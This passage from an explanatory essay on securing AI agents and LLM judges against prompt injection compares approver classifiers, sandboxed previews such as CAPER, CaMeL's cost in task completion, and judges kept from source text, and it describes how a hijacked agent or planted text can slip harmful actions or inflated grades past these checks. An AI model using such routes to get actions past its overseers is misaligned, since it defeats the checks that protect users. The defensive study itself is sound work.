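Isolation keeps untrusted text from reaching the approver directly, but the agent still writes the action under review. If a web page has hijacked the agent, the attacker indirectly influences the file names, web addresses and messages in that action. Anthropic acknowledges that such an injection may then get past the classifier too. This is harder than a direct attack because the agent has to produce a harmful action that looks like something the user wanted.

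Metadata has the same weakness. Parker claims only that the web can't poison Chrome's critic "directly", and doesn't list the fields the critic receives. A product name, a web address or the text of a message may contain words that a stranger chose, while a price or an action type chosen from a short list has no room for an instruction. The safest metadata is therefore numbers, fixed categories and facts that the browser establishes itself.

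An approver can also make a mistake because the action's text doesn't reveal what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

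CAPER runs a command in a container with no network access, records what changes, and gives the approver a short report. If the approver refuses, CAPER restores the earlier state. The paper introducing CAPER tests it on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a task in which the same command is harmless. Auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's classifier, left damage in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. With the same agent and approver model in Claude Code, CAPER left damage in 6.9%. CAPER also blocked fewer of the harmless commands, 2.0% compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

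This solution gives up some isolation, because the report can include changed text from files and the approver also sees the conversation with shortened tool outputs. Wu and colleagues recognise that an attacker could plant text in the report, but they didn't test such an attack.

In one of their comparisons, however, the approver worked better with less text. When it was given only the command and the report, 1.0% of tasks ended in damage and it blocked no harmless commands. When it was also given the full conversation, 7.8% of tasks ended in damage and it blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. Destroying a protected file is almost always wrong, so the approver rarely needed the user's request to judge a command. But it would need the request to decide whether an agent should send a particular email.

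### What isolation costs

Stricter control usually means that an agent completes fewer tasks. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, compared CaMeL and auto mode on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks with planted injections. They offered each system tool calls that the task didn't need and recorded which ones it would allow. If w(c) is the harm that call c could do, the score is

Σ w(c) over the unneeded calls allowed / Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls.

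The weights range from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action such as a payment. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 writes CaMeL's programs and runs auto mode's classifier.

| Measure | CaMeL | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | 9.0% | 30.1% |
| Planted attacks whose calls it would allow | 16 of 609 | 74 of 581 |
| Ordinary tasks completed without and with the defence | 86.6% → 64.9% | 92.4% → 89.0% |

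CaMeL would have permitted fewer harmful actions than auto mode, but it reduced task completion by about 22 percentage points, compared with about three for auto mode. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced completion by only four points, though from a lower starting level. The second row counts attacks the defence would have permitted if the agent had attempted them, not attacks that succeeded. Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls its agent issued, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same calls.

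A scorer that judges content can reach wrong verdicts when it is kept away from untrusted text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave the same judges the same texts with and without the source material. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain this information. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with the answer in three attempts. When it also received them, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

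The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims checked by people, three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it still scored lower than the cheapest judge did with it.

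Anthropic found the opposite when it designed auto mode. Adding tool results and the agent's prose to the classifier's input made the classifier worse at recognising actions that exceeded the user's request. The two findings are consistent if withholding text harms a scorer only when the verdict depends on that text. A judge needs the source to decide whether an answer agrees with it, but an approver can often compare an action with a request without seeing what the agent read.

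Feedback from a judge that lacks the material can also do harm. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model revised its answers after reading a judge's report. When the judge had seen the answers but not the instructions they were supposed to follow, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without a report raised the share to 87%. Chrome's critic and auto mode both return reasons for a refusal, but both receive the user's request, so their feedback probably does less harm.

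The judge doesn't need the whole source. On 166 answers, it found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, and 92.7% when given everything. The selected sentences made up 11% of the material. Using only them raised false alarms from 3.36 to 3.73 per sound answer.

None of these experiments included hostile text, so operators should be careful in applying their results. If the support assistant's judge receives every retrieved passage as its source, the fraudulent phone number in the forum post will look well supported. Choosing the passages closest to the draft could make this worse, because the post contains exactly the claim under review. The software should first restrict the judge's source to the company's own pages and then select among them by relevance, so that the judge has information to check the draft against without the attacker gaining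 a second way to influence the result.

Kumar and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another. They combined its results into a graph of claims and evidence. On 390 answers with sources, this system found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model acting as judge, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries, flagging 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrase as unsupported. Like the cross-encoders used in ranking, an entailment model doesn't learn to follow instructions, so an attacker would mainly have to exploit its learned errors.

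### Partial isolation for scorers of content

An operator who can't keep hostile text away from a scorer can still limit its effect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) works through ten example applications and argues that suitable restrictions can provide meaningful security without making agents much less useful. Four restrictions are particularly relevant to content scorers.

Fixed-format output follows from Willison's exception for categories that software can check. The judge may return only a value from a short list, and the system fails closed on anything else. A choice among k values carries at most log₂ k bits, or about 2.3 bits for a five-point scale, which is too little to pass an instruction to the next model. A written explanation beside the grade could carry an instruction if another model reads it, for example to improve the draft. The fixed format also does not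 make the grade correct, and most of the attackers described in earlier sections wanted only a different grade.

A judge also doesn't need tools, and without them a hijacked judge can only return a wrong verdict. If it can search the web, hostile text may lead it to more hostile text, and if it can look up customer records, it may reveal them.

Scoring one item per call, with no memory of earlier calls, limits the damage to the item that contains the attack. With a pointwise reranker, for example, a hostile forum post can directly change only its own score, though a high enough score still puts it first. However, Raina and colleagues found it easier to inflate separate grades with one reusable phrase than to win comparisons with one. An operator who worries more about reusable phrases than about one document disrupting the scoring of others may therefore prefer comparisons.

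The most useful restriction is to leave the final decision to ordinary code that combines the judge's verdict with facts the judged text can't change. In the support assistant, this code could include the phone number check described earlier and keep forum posts below the official returns page regardless of the reranker's scores. For refunds, it could require a real order and cap the payment at the price paid. The company would still lose money each time an attack succeeded, but no more than that price.

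The rule is strongest when the judge can only reject items that the rule would otherwise allow. A forged approval then can't admit an item that the rule refuses. Hostile text can still make the judge reject good items, so the operator also needs a fallback.

Some questions have no facts for a rule to check. If a forum post recommends an unusual way to reset a router and the company's pages don't mention it, the operator has to trust a judge that reads the post, ask a person, or leave the advice out.
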